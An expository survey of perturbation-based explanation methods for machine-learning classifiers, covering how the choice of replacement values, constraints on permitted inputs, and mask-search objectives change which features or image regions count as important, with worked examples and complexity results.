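# Importance by perturbation: how the choice of replacement decides which parts of an input count as important

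## Removing part of an input to see whether it matters

Perturbation-based explanation methods identify which parts of an input affect a machine-learning model's output. The user alters one part of the input, runs the model again and compares the new output with the old. The part counts as important if the output changes a lot and unimportant if it barely changes. The user only needs to be able to run the model, not to know how it works internally, so the procedure applies equally to an image classifier and a hospital's risk model. However, there are many ways to alter a part of an input, and they do not all give the same answer about whether that part is important.

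Most of the models in this literature are classifiers, which take an input and return one number for each possible class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical one on 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, and its output is a list of 1,000 probabilities, one for each class of object. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. The score is the number the model gives to the predicted class. If the network predicts "pomeranian" with a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9.

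A table of patient data is a useful second example alongside the photograph. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a table of gene activity in the tumours of 510 breast cancer patients, with one row per patient and one column for each of 100 genes. It predicts the molecular subtype of each tumour with a logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results.

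A feature is one unit of the input that a user can alter: a pixel or a small patch in the photograph, a column in the table. A region is any set of features, connected or not, so a dog's two ears make a region, and so do a patient's age and cholesterol. A mask is a list with one number per feature, where 1 keeps the feature and 0 replaces it. Write x for the input, m for the mask and r for the replacement values. The altered input then has in position i the value

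mᵢ · xᵢ + (1 − mᵢ) · rᵢ

Suppose a patient is aged 61, with a blood pressure of 150 and a cholesterol level of 6.2, and the replacement values are the averages in the table, say 54, 130 and 5.1. The mask (1, 0, 1) keeps the patient's age and cholesterol level and changes the blood pressure to 130. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same convention and also allows fractions in the mask, which blend the original value with the replacement.

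### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or merely used the surroundings, as it might if it recognised boats by the water. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the output, moved the square and repeated the measurement. The square travels in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the procedure, and the changes at all its positions form a heat map of the image. This is the occlusion method. For a patch P, its measure of importance is a subtraction:

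importance of P = f(x) − f(x with P replaced)

where f is the function that turns an input into a score.

In one photograph, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. Zeiler and Fergus also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. It was "pomeranian" for most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball in view. The two maps can differ because a large drop in a label's probability may not change the prediction, while a small drop can change it if another class was almost as probable.

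In the second photograph, writing on a car produced the strongest response in the network's upper layers, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the car's wheel. In the third, people's faces produced the strongest internal response, while the output depended on a dog. A strong response inside the network is therefore a poor guide to what the prediction depends on, which is a good reason to test the output directly. Three photographs are enough to demonstrate the method, but too few to show how often such a network depends on the object and how often on the scenery.

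The logic of removal is much older than neural networks. Covert and colleagues trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by comparing a case that has some circumstance with an otherwise identical case that lacks it. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning a subtractive counterfactual.

### Evidence that the input holds twice

Suppose the photograph contains two Pomeranians, far apart, and either one is enough for the label. When the square covers one dog, the other still supports the prediction. The score therefore hardly changes wherever the square is placed, and the heat map is blank even though the two dogs are the only evidence for the label.

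A formula with two features shows the same thing. Let each feature be 1 when its dog is visible and 0 when it is covered, and let the score be the larger of the two, max(x₁, x₂). With both dogs visible, the score is 1. Covering either one leaves the score at 1, so each feature has an importance of zero, but covering both lowers the score to 0. The product x₁ · x₂ gives the opposite distortion, because covering either dog lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each feature then has an importance of 1, and the two importances add up to 2, even though covering both dogs lowers the score by only 1.

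Both errors arise because occlusion compares the full input only with the full input minus one patch. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this leaves every other combination of features untested. Covert and colleagues found signs of the problem in a model that used 12 census features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The importances from removing one feature at a time differed from those of most other summaries. They suggest the likely reason is saturation, meaning that losing one feature makes little difference when the other eleven remain. The problem was worse on images of handwritten digits. When they scored the images with a second model they had trained to handle missing pixels, removing a single pixel had a negligible effect and the resulting map was mostly noise.

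A larger square helps when the two pieces of evidence are neighbours, but makes the map coarser. It doesn't help with two dogs at opposite edges of the picture, or with two columns of a table, which have no natural distance between them. The general remedy is to test regions of any shape, but an input with d features has 2ᵈ possible regions. The 12 census features give 4,096, few enough for Covert and colleagues to train a separate model for each. The 100 genes give about 10³⁰, which is too many to test. Some methods therefore search for one region, either the smallest whose replacement destroys the prediction or the smallest that is sufficient to preserve it. Others average over many regions. The Shapley value, for example, averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which features can be added.

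### Why removal always means replacement

Most models do not allow part of an input to be literally removed, because they are functions of a fixed list of numbers. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network, for example, multiplies every number in the image by a weight and cannot handle a position with no number in it. In the logistic regression, skipping the term for a missing gene has the same effect as entering a zero, which is a value like any other, just as a zero in a column for age means a newborn.

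Even "set it to zero" is ambiguous, because the result depends on whether it happens before or after preprocessing. Zeiler and Fergus subtract from each pixel its average over all the training images before the first layer. Setting a pixel to zero before this subtraction makes it black, while setting it to zero afterwards gives it the average colour. Sarpong and Commey note that the average ImageNet picture is a uniform grey.

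Covert and colleagues define removal precisely by writing F(x, S) for the model's output when the user keeps only the features in the set S. Two inputs that agree on the features in S must produce the same output, even if they differ elsewhere, and F should match the original model f when S contains every feature. Filling the gaps with black satisfies both conditions, and so does filling them with average values or averaging the score over values from other patients. The original model defines outputs only for complete inputs, so the person who writes the explanation has to choose a replacement rule, which is the rule or distribution that provides new values for the removed features.

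A second difficulty is that replacement can create off-distribution inputs, which the training distribution (the probability distribution that produced the training examples) would almost never produce. One example is a photograph of a dog with a flat grey square where its face should be. In a table of patients, replacing one patient's height with that of another chosen at random may produce a four-year-old who is 180 centimetres tall. The model still returns a score for such inputs, but training adjusted its weights only to give good outputs on inputs from the training distribution, so nothing in training checked that score.

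Sarpong and Commey mention a case that shows how much this matters, in which the data always have x₁ = x₂, so only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. We can compare three models on the input (1, 1), using zero as the replacement value.

| Model | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (1, 1) | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

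The three functions agree on every input that can occur, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. Their importances are completely different because the test evaluates the functions at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where training did not constrain their values. These importances reflect real differences between the functions, which may matter to someone who wants to know what a piece of software computes. They are less useful for explaining why the model gave a particular score to a realistic input.

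The grey square raises a similar doubt. The score may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the sharp-edged grey patch itself disturbs the network. The "tennis ball" result favours the first explanation, since the new label matches something in the picture, whereas a network that was merely disturbed could have given any label. Most drops in a heat map don't come with a check like this.

### Three choices that make up a method

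Zeroing, blurring, shuffling and sampling have led to many named methods, which often look unrelated at first. Covert and colleagues examined 26 of them and found that three choices are enough to specify each one: how it removes features, which model output it studies, and how it summarises the results.

The removal choice is the replacement rule, together with a few alternatives such as training a new model without the feature.

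The choice of output also matters, though it is easy to overlook. Many methods measure the model's score for a single input. Others measure its error on that input, which depends on the true label, or its average error over a whole dataset. Score and error can move differently from what the word "importance" suggests. If the model wrongly gives a healthy patient a high probability of disease, a feature that pushed the probability up raises both the score and the error. The scale matters too. Falls in probability from 0.999 to 0.990 and from 0.500 to 0.491 are the same size, but on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), the first is a drop of about 2.3 and the second of about 0.04.

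The summary is necessary because nobody can read a list of 2ᵈ outputs. It may be one number per feature or a single selected region.

Four well-known methods combine these choices differently. Occlusion slides a square across an image, covering one part at a time. A permutation test shuffles the values in one column of a table and measures how much the model's error grows. Meaningful Perturbations, by Fong and Vedaldi, looks for a small region of an image that lowers the score when blurred. KernelSHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, fills the removed features with values from the data and computes Shapley values.

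| Method | How it removes features | Output it studies | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to a constant | Score for one input | Drop in score for each patch alone |
| Permutation test | Draws them from other rows | Error over the dataset | Rise in error for each feature alone |
| Meaningful Perturbations | Blurs them | Score for one input | A small region whose removal gives a low score |
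| KernelSHAP | Draws them from other rows | Score for one input | Shapley value of each feature |

The entries follow a shorter version of the same work, Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (2020), with one adjustment. That paper lists occlusion under "zeros", but Zeiler and Fergus used grey. The two descriptions would agree if the zeros were entered after subtracting the average image. Zhou and colleagues later kept the moving patch but filled it with random pixel values, which changes only the first choice.

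The three choices are independent, so any removal rule can go with any output and any summary. Covert and colleagues used this to build and test 80 combinations, 68 of them new. One can also vary one choice while holding the other two fixed.

On the census data, Covert and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared explanations for 256 people under six ways of removing features. Replacing features with a default (the average, or the most common category) gave importances very different from the rest, and so did drawing them uniformly from their whole range. Drawing the removed features from the data jointly gave almost the same results as drawing them one by one, which Covert and colleagues attributed to weak dependence between the features, or to a model that had not learned the dependence. The explanations differed more on the handwritten digits. The replacement rule can therefore matter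 a great deal or hardly at all, and one cannot tell which from the rule's name.

Sarpong and Commey give an arithmetic example, free of experimental noise, using the model x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1). With replacement values (0, 0), the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. With replacement values (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit, because replacing x₁ with 1 changes nothing. Only the replacement values differ between the two cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two explanations use different replacement values, a disagreement between them reflects that choice and gives no information about the model. This raises the question of how far the set of important features depends on the replacement rule when the model and input are fixed.

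## The smallest region that flips a prediction, and the smallest that keeps it

The effect of a replacement rule depends partly on whether the user wants the smallest region that destroys the prediction or the smallest that preserves it. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, named these the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. In their definitions, which are for images, removing the destroying region prevents a confident classification, and the sufficient region alone allows one.

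Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a photograph of seals. The sufficient region is very small and shows only one seal, including part of its whiskered face. They remark that even a person would find it hard to recognise, yet the classifier labels it "seal" with over 90% confidence. The destroying region is much larger because it has to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture.

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, apply the distinction to a picture of two dogs, the case where the sliding grey square failed. With the score max(x₁, x₂), the smallest sufficient region is {1} or {2}, and the smallest destroying region is {1, 2}. For the product x₁ · x₂, the sizes swap. Comparing the two sizes therefore shows whether the evidence is duplicated or jointly necessary.

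Dabkowski and Gal wanted a single region that does well on both counts. A single region is convenient for drawing one outline on a picture, but it loses this information, because the smallest region that both destroys and suffices is {1, 2} for the maximum and the product alike.

### Every replacement, some replacement, or most of them

If the replacement rule supplies a single value for each feature, such as grey, replacing a region produces one altered input, and the prediction either changes or does not. If the rule allows several values, the user has to specify how many of them must change the prediction. The exact definitions in the literature on formal explanation specify this with the words "every" and "some".

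Suppose each of n features is 0 or 1 and the model f also returns 0 or 1. Let x be the input to explain and S a region.

- S is a *sufficient reason* if every input z that agrees with x on S has f(z) = f(x).
- S is a *contrastive reason* if some input z that agrees with x outside S has f(z) ≠ f(x).

A sufficient reason is a region that preserves the prediction whatever values the other features take, and a contrastive reason is a region that can flip it. We will call them "sufficient regions" and "flipping regions".

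Suppose a model returns 1 when at least two of its three binary features are 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1). If we fix only feature 1, the other two have four possible settings. Three of them preserve the prediction, but setting both to 0 flips it. So {1} is not sufficient to keep the prediction, and changing {2, 3} can flip it. Any two features together are sufficient to keep it.

One bad setting out of four is enough to disqualify {1}, which many people find too strict. A third reading therefore asks how often the prediction survives. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) defines this as the fraction of settings that preserve the prediction, which is 3/4 for {1}. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a probability and a threshold δ, and call S sufficient if

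Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ

where z comes from a distribution that the user chooses. That distribution is the replacement rule. With all settings equally likely, {1} is sufficient at δ = 0.7 but not at δ = 0.8. Since the model returns 0 or 1 and f(x) = 1 here, the probability is also the model's average score over the replacements.

The contrastive version requires the prediction to change with probability at least δ when the features in S vary. Bassan and colleagues write that δ = 1 recovers the strict definitions. This is true for sufficient regions if every input has nonzero probability, but not for flipping regions, whose strict definition requires only that some replacement changes the prediction, which corresponds to any probability above zero. If all settings of the features in S are equally likely, the probability of a change cannot reach 1, because one of the settings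 is the original input.

Adding features to a sufficient region always leaves it sufficient under the strict definition, but can make it insufficient under the probabilistic one. Suppose a model returns 1 except when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the input is (1, 1). If nothing is kept, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the prediction stays the same with probability 3/4. If x₂ = 1 is kept, the probability falls to 1/2, because the model then returns 1 only when x₁ = 1. At δ = 0.7, the empty region is therefore sufficient, but the larger region {2} is not.

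### Restricting the replacements to permitted inputs

The strict test covers every possible replacement, including absurd ones. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes a decision tree that classifies small images as "0" or "1". A set of pixels might settle the answer for every image of either digit and still fail the test, because some way of filling in the remaining pixels, perhaps with part of a cat, changes the tree's answer.

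Their remedy is a second function, π, which returns 1 for the inputs that an explanation may consider and 0 for all others. The inputs with π(z) = 1 are the permitted inputs. The definitions become:

- S is sufficient if, for every z that agrees with x on S, π(z) = 1 implies f(z) = f(x).
- S can flip the prediction if some z agrees with x outside S and has both π(z) = 1 and f(z) ≠ f(x).

Setting π to 1 everywhere gives back the unrestricted definitions. In practice π might be a neural network trained to recognise off-distribution inputs. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that building a good one is hard, and it can be harder than the original classification task.

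When the permitted set shrinks but still contains x, the smallest region that flips the prediction stays the same size or grows, and the smallest sufficient region stays the same size or shrinks. A region can flip the prediction only if some permitted input agrees with x outside the region and gets a different prediction. Shrinking the set may remove such inputs but cannot add any, so some regions may lose the ability to flip the prediction and none can gain it. A region is sufficient if no permitted input agrees with x inside the region and gets a different prediction, so every sufficient region remains sufficient, and smaller ones may become sufficient. If x is the only permitted input, no region flips the prediction and the empty region is sufficient.

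Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, proved the half about sufficient regions. In one of their examples, doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, so the reason "drug A was prescribed and drug B was not" shortens to "drug A was prescribed". There is no limit to how many features a constraint can remove from a reason. If x₁ = 1 forces all the other features to be 1, a reason that lists n features can shrink to the first one alone.

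Gorji and Rubin also found a simple way to compute the restricted regions, which is to treat every forbidden input as if the model had preserved the prediction there and then run an ordinary unrestricted search for sufficient regions. Treating forbidden inputs as if they had changed the prediction produces the longest reasons of all, since each forbidden input becomes one more counterexample to exclude.

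Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, proved both halves and measured the effect. They extracted if-then rules that held without exception in the training data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and permitted only inputs that obey the rules. They then compared the smallest regions with and without the rules for three kinds of model. These are the average sizes for the census income data:

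| Model | Smallest sufficient region, all inputs | With rules | Smallest flipping region, all inputs | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Binarised neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Without the rules, changing one feature was nearly always enough to flip the decision list's prediction, while keeping the prediction required more than seven features. The rules halved the number of features needed to keep the prediction and raised the number needed to flip it by more than half. The reduction in sufficient regions was sometimes smaller. For boosted trees on lending data, they shrank only from 1.99 to 1.80 features, although the flipping regions grew from 1.00 to 2.04.

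The rules only approximate what is possible. On held-out data, the average rule was right about 99% of the time, but each dataset had roughly 2,000 rules, so some real people probably broke at least one and fell outside the permitted set.

The features in the smallest region can also change while its size stays the same. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a model predicts whether a + b + c is odd or even, and the data always have a = b. At (1, 1, 1), changing any one feature flips the prediction if all inputs are permitted. If only inputs with a = b are permitted, a and b have to change together, which never affects whether the sum is odd. The smallest size is still 1, but {c} is now the only minimal flipping region.

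### A feature that copies another

The earlier case, in which the data always have x₂ = x₁, shows what the restriction does. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, and the input is (1, 1). We can permit either all four possible inputs or only the two that occur in the data.

| Region | Can flip, all inputs | Can flip, real data only | Sufficient, all inputs | Sufficient, real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
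| {1} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {2} | no | no | no | yes |
| {1, 2} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

When all inputs are permitted, changing {1} flips the prediction and keeping {1} preserves it, which matches the model's formula. When only real data is permitted, changing x₁ alone would give (0, 1), which never occurs, so a flip requires changing {1, 2}. Keeping {2} also becomes sufficient to preserve the prediction, because x₂ = 1 guarantees x₁ = 1 among real inputs and therefore guarantees the output, even though the model never reads x₂.

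The answer x₂ is correct for a user who wants to predict the model's output on real cases, but wrong for one who wants to know which columns the software reads. A better search under the restriction would not help the second user, because restricted explanations depend only on the model's values at permitted inputs. Gorji and Rubin list this dependence as a property that a good definition should have. But it also means that the three models compared earlier, x₁, x₁ · x₂ and max(x₁, x₂), get identical explanations when the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). An auditor checking whether a lending model uses a forbidden column would need to test inputs outside that set. Real columns are seldom perfect copies of each other, so mixed inputs such as (0, 1) are usually rare rather than impossible.

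Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call a region like {2} superfluous. They object that earlier work excluded impossible inputs but ignored the dependencies that the same constraints create between explanations. They describe a model that returns 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "is a woman" and "is pregnant" are each sufficient, but the second adds nothing because the first already covers everyone it covers.

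The number of such extra regions can be very large. Suppose the model's output is just the value of its last feature, and in all possible data that feature is 1 exactly when at least half of the others are 1. If there are 20 others, all equal to 1 in the input, then any ten of them are sufficient. Besides the last feature itself, that makes 184,756 minimal sufficient regions, all consisting of features the model doesn't use.

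Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to compare explanations by coverage, the set of permitted inputs that share an explanation's feature values. They discard an explanation if another covers everything it covers and more. This removes "is pregnant", because "is a woman" covers more people, and the 184,756 regions, because the last feature covers more inputs than any of them.

However, coverage cannot distinguish a feature from its perfect copy. If the only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the explanations x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 both cover only (1, 1), so they tie. Cooper and Amgoud's most selective definition keeps one of the tied explanations but doesn't specify which, so it may keep the one that uses the feature the model ignores.

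### How flipping and sufficient regions determine each other

A region can flip the prediction exactly when its complement (all the other features) is not sufficient. Both conditions mean that some permitted input agrees with x on the complement but receives a different prediction.

Every flipping region shares at least one feature with every sufficient region. If they shared none, changing the flipping region would leave the whole sufficient region in place, and the prediction could not change. Conversely, any region that shares a feature with every sufficient region can flip the prediction, because the rest of the input contains no sufficient region and so does not guarantee the prediction.

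A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each set in the collection. It is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The minimal flipping regions are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient regions, and vice versa. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) established this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by applying Raymond Reiter's 1987 result on diagnosing faults.

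The argument holds for any set of permitted inputs, as long as both definitions use the same set. The link therefore still holds under the restriction, as Yu and colleagues note. In the copied-feature example, the minimal sufficient regions on real data are {1} and {2}, and the only minimal set that includes a feature from each is {1, 2}.

A decision list from Yu and colleagues predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for an unmarried man whose relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. It therefore predicts a low income for a separated man whose relationship is "not in family". If all inputs are allowed, changing just his marital status, relationship or sex can flip the prediction, but all three must be held fixed to guarantee that it stays the same.

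Two of their rules are that husbands are married and that men who are not in a family are separated. With these rules added, changing only his status to "married" breaks the second rule, and changing only his relationship to "husband" breaks the first. The minimal flipping regions are now {sex} and {status, relationship}. A sufficient region must include a feature from each, so the minimal sufficient regions are {sex, status} and {sex, relationship}.

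The link can fail when the replacement is a single fixed value. Suppose a model returns 1 when its two features differ and 0 otherwise, the input is (1, 1), and removed features are replaced with 0. Replacing either feature alone flips the prediction, but replacing both gives (0, 0) and restores it. The empty region therefore counts as sufficient, and no flipping region can share a feature with it. Under the "some replacement" reading, {1, 2} does flip the prediction, because its replacements include changing just one feature. Grey squares and blurred patches are fixed values in this sense, so a flipping region found with one of them need not correspond to any sufficient region.

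Ignatiev and colleagues used the link to list every minimal region of both kinds for boosted-tree models on six datasets. In the census income data, each person had on average 9.4 minimal sufficient regions and 11.9 minimal flipping regions. In a German credit dataset, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8. A method that reports one region therefore usually leaves out many others. The flipping regions tended to be smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the sufficient ones.

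A feature that can flip the prediction on its own is especially informative, since it belongs to every sufficient region. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to separate real handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network. For a real "6", many of the pixels that could each flip the prediction alone were at the edge of the image. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there and real digits seldom did, so the model seems to have relied on a defect of the generator. Ignatiev and colleagues had placed no restriction on pixel values. Allowing only realistic digits might have excluded the changes that revealed this reliance.

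### What the restriction costs to compute

The smallest region that flips a decision tree's prediction is easy to find when all inputs are permitted. Each path of tests through the tree ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. For each leaf with the opposite prediction, an algorithm can count the features of x that would have to change for x to reach it. The leaf with the lowest count gives the smallest region. The running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size.

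Amir and colleagues proved that the problem becomes NP-complete if a neural network defines the permitted inputs. A computer can easily check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a polynomial-time way to find one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from the network. If a tree gives one answer at x and the opposite answer everywhere else, any other permitted input flips the prediction. The task is then to find the permitted input that differs from x in the fewest features, which is a question only about the network.

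Their results cover linear classifiers and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. Some of the problems fall into two harder classes, Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete. In a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed region is hard, because it means ruling out every possible replacement. A #P-complete problem involves counting solutions rather than finding one.

| Task | Decision diagram, all inputs | Decision diagram, network decides | Linear classifier, all inputs | Linear classifier, network decides |
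|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest flipping region | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient region | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the replacements that flip | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Using the same simple kind of model for the classifier and the detector of permitted inputs might avoid the extra computation. Amir and colleagues call a class of models self-aligned if any classifier and detector from that class can be merged efficiently into one model of the same class, whose ordinary explanations are the restricted explanations of the classifier. They report that decision trees and neural networks have this property. Two trees can be merged by attaching a copy of the detector to every leaf of the classifier.

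Linear classifiers lack the property, assuming NP-complete problems can't be solved in polynomial time. Suppose the input starts as all zeros, and changing a feature to 1 adds its weight to a total. The classifier flips when the total reaches 100, and the detector permits only totals up to 100. A permitted flip then requires a set of weights that adds up to exactly 100. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, even though the classifier and the detector are each simple linear models.

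Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test also adds computation, because checking whether an explanation passes it is as hard as the complement of a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. They therefore suggest checking explanations only against the rows of a dataset, which takes polynomial time and works for any model. However, explanations can then contradict each other. If the data contain mice and eagles but no platypus, "it milks its young" can explain why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" can explain why an eagle is not, but a platypus does both.

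The probability reading makes it harder to find a minimal sufficient region, meaning one with no smaller sufficient region inside it. Under the strict definition, such a region is easy to find by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient, though the result may not be the smallest sufficient region by count. With probabilities, this method can stop too early, because dropping one more feature may take the probability below the threshold while dropping two would bring it back up to the threshold. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Arenas and others that finding even a minimal region under the probability reading is NP-hard for decision trees with independent features.

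The problem becomes much easier if the same region is used for every input and the probability is averaged over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues proved that keeping an additional feature never lowers this average. In the earlier model that returns 1 except at (0, 1), keeping x₂ lowered the probability from 3/4 to 1/2 for the input (1, 1), but it raises the average over all four inputs from 0.625 to 0.75. Dropping features one at a time therefore works, and if the distribution is a fixed dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time.

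The gap is even wider for the smallest region by count. For a single prediction of a neural network or a tree ensemble, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a region within any fixed multiple of the smallest size unless P = NP, even when the dataset has one row. For a flipping region that serves all inputs, a simple greedy method guarantees a size within some multiple of the smallest if the features are independent. That multiple grows only logarithmically with the number of rows. Using one region for all inputs makes sense for the columns of a table, but much less for photographs, where an object can appear anywhere.

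These results describe the worst case, and *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the complexity is still unknown for many combinations of model and explanation. The problem can be much easier for particular models. Yu and colleagues found that adding their rules made sufficient regions faster to compute for all three kinds of model, because the solver had fewer combinations to rule out. But their tables had at most a few dozen features, while the photographs in the first section have 50,176 pixels. For images, Fong and Vedaldi gave up the guarantee of a smallest region and used gradient descent to search for a good mask.

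## How the smallest region is searched for

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ possible regions, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Even if we cut the photograph into just 64 square patches, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ regions, and a computer that tests a thousand altered images per second would need almost 600 million years to try them all. Search methods therefore test a tiny fraction of the regions, and they differ in how they choose which to try next.

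### A mask that can take fractions

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched over soft masks, whose values can be any number between 0 and 1. With blur as the fill, a value of 1 leaves the pixel sharp, 0 blurs it fully, and values in between blur it partly. The score then changes smoothly with the mask, so it has a gradient, which tells us how much the score changes when each mask value increases slightly. Gradient descent uses this to adjust all the values at once, in many small steps.

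The steps lower a quantity known as the objective. Write xₘ for the image altered with mask m. The objective for finding a destroying region is

λ · Σ(1 − mᵢ) + f(xₘ)

The first term penalises size by adding up the amount of replacement and multiplying it by a weight λ. The second term is the score that remains. The total is low only when replacing a small region leaves little of the score. For a sufficient region, the objective is λ · Σmᵢ − f(xₘ), which penalises the size of the part the mask keeps and rewards a high score.

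The replacement rule affects the search directly. With one mask value mᵢ per pixel and a fixed fill r, the derivative of the score with respect to mᵢ is (xᵢ − rᵢ) times the derivative with respect to the altered pixel. If a pixel already has the colour of the fill, the first factor is zero, so the size penalty alone sets its mask value, however much the network relies on that pixel.

Fong and Vedaldi ran their search on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a strong blur as the fill. Their mask had only 28 by 28 values, each covering a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and they adjusted it for 300 steps. The search started from a blurred disc in the centre of the picture, just large enough to remove nearly all the score. Gradient descent stops improving once no small change to the mask helps, so the region it finds may depend on the starting disc and may not be the smallest.

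### Masks that defeat the classifier without hiding the object

With the simple objective above, the search often found masks that did not cover the object. In a photograph of a cup, the mask added fine swirls along the rim, and GoogLeNet no longer recognised the picture. In a photograph of a maypole, which *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) also discusses, the mask left the maypole uncovered and put sharp-edged marks in the sky. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask whose changes to a photograph of a tabby cat are almost invisible but still destroy the prediction.

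The search can produce adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. Soft masks give the search many ways to produce them. A mask with the value 0.98 at every pixel has the same size penalty as one that completely replaces 2% of the pixels, although the first hides nothing. By varying the amounts slightly from pixel to pixel, the search can make tens of thousands of tiny changes that all lower the score.

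The sliding grey square is less exposed to this problem because nobody chooses its positions for their effect on the score. Gradient descent, however, lowers the score as far as it can. If the replacement rule allows off-distribution inputs on which the network fails, the search tends to find them. A fill that does little harm in a fixed test can therefore be a poor choice for a search.

Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artefacts reveal something true about the network, but they want to describe how it behaves in normal operation, where pictures like these would almost never occur.

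### Jitter, smoothness and coarse masks

Their full objective adds a smoothness penalty and averages the score over small random shifts:

λ₁ · Σ(1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ · Σ|∇mᵢ|³ + average of f(xₘ) over shifts

Here ∇mᵢ is the difference between a mask value and its neighbours. The shifts, or jitter, move the picture relative to the mask by up to three pixels, so an artefact that works only when the mask lines up exactly with the pixels loses its effect. This assumes that an alteration counts only if its effect survives a slight displacement.

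Abrupt changes raise the smoothness penalty more than gradual ones. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbours adds 1, whereas ten steps of 0.1 add only 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. The penalty therefore favours soft edges over thin lines and scattered dots. It also favours compact regions, because a square of 10 by 10 cells has a boundary of 40 cell edges, while four separate squares of 5 by 5 cells cover the same area with a boundary of 80. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that the evidence lies in a few rounded patches.

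The coarse mask cannot represent patterns finer than its 8-pixel blocks. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method gave no clear result for very small objects and attributed this to the size and smoothness penalties.

All three remedies limit which alterations the search may consider. As with the restriction to permitted inputs, this can enlarge the smallest destroying region but cannot shrink it. The remedies exclude the shapes that artefacts usually take without checking whether a given alteration is an artefact, so they may also exclude evidence that the classifier really depends on.

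*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small photographs, that made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, even though people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. Those pixels alone were enough for high accuracy on test images, so the patterns in them were real regularities in the dataset. A search that allows only smooth masks would probably miss these patterns, so a smooth result cannot show that the classifier uses smooth regions.

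The penalties are also not always strong enough to prevent artefacts. Fong and Vedaldi list the same penalty weights for the maypole mask as for their finished method, but they made the maypole mask with a constant colour as the fill. They found that constant colours and noise produce artefacts more easily than blur does, because they allow sharp contrasts.

Fong and Vedaldi checked their finished masks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They smoothed each mask further, used a cut-off to turn it into a plain region, and replaced that region with a constant colour, noise or blur. The score fell quickly with all three replacements. The cut-off removes any fine pattern of mask values, so this is good evidence that the regions matter, though not that they are the smallest ones.

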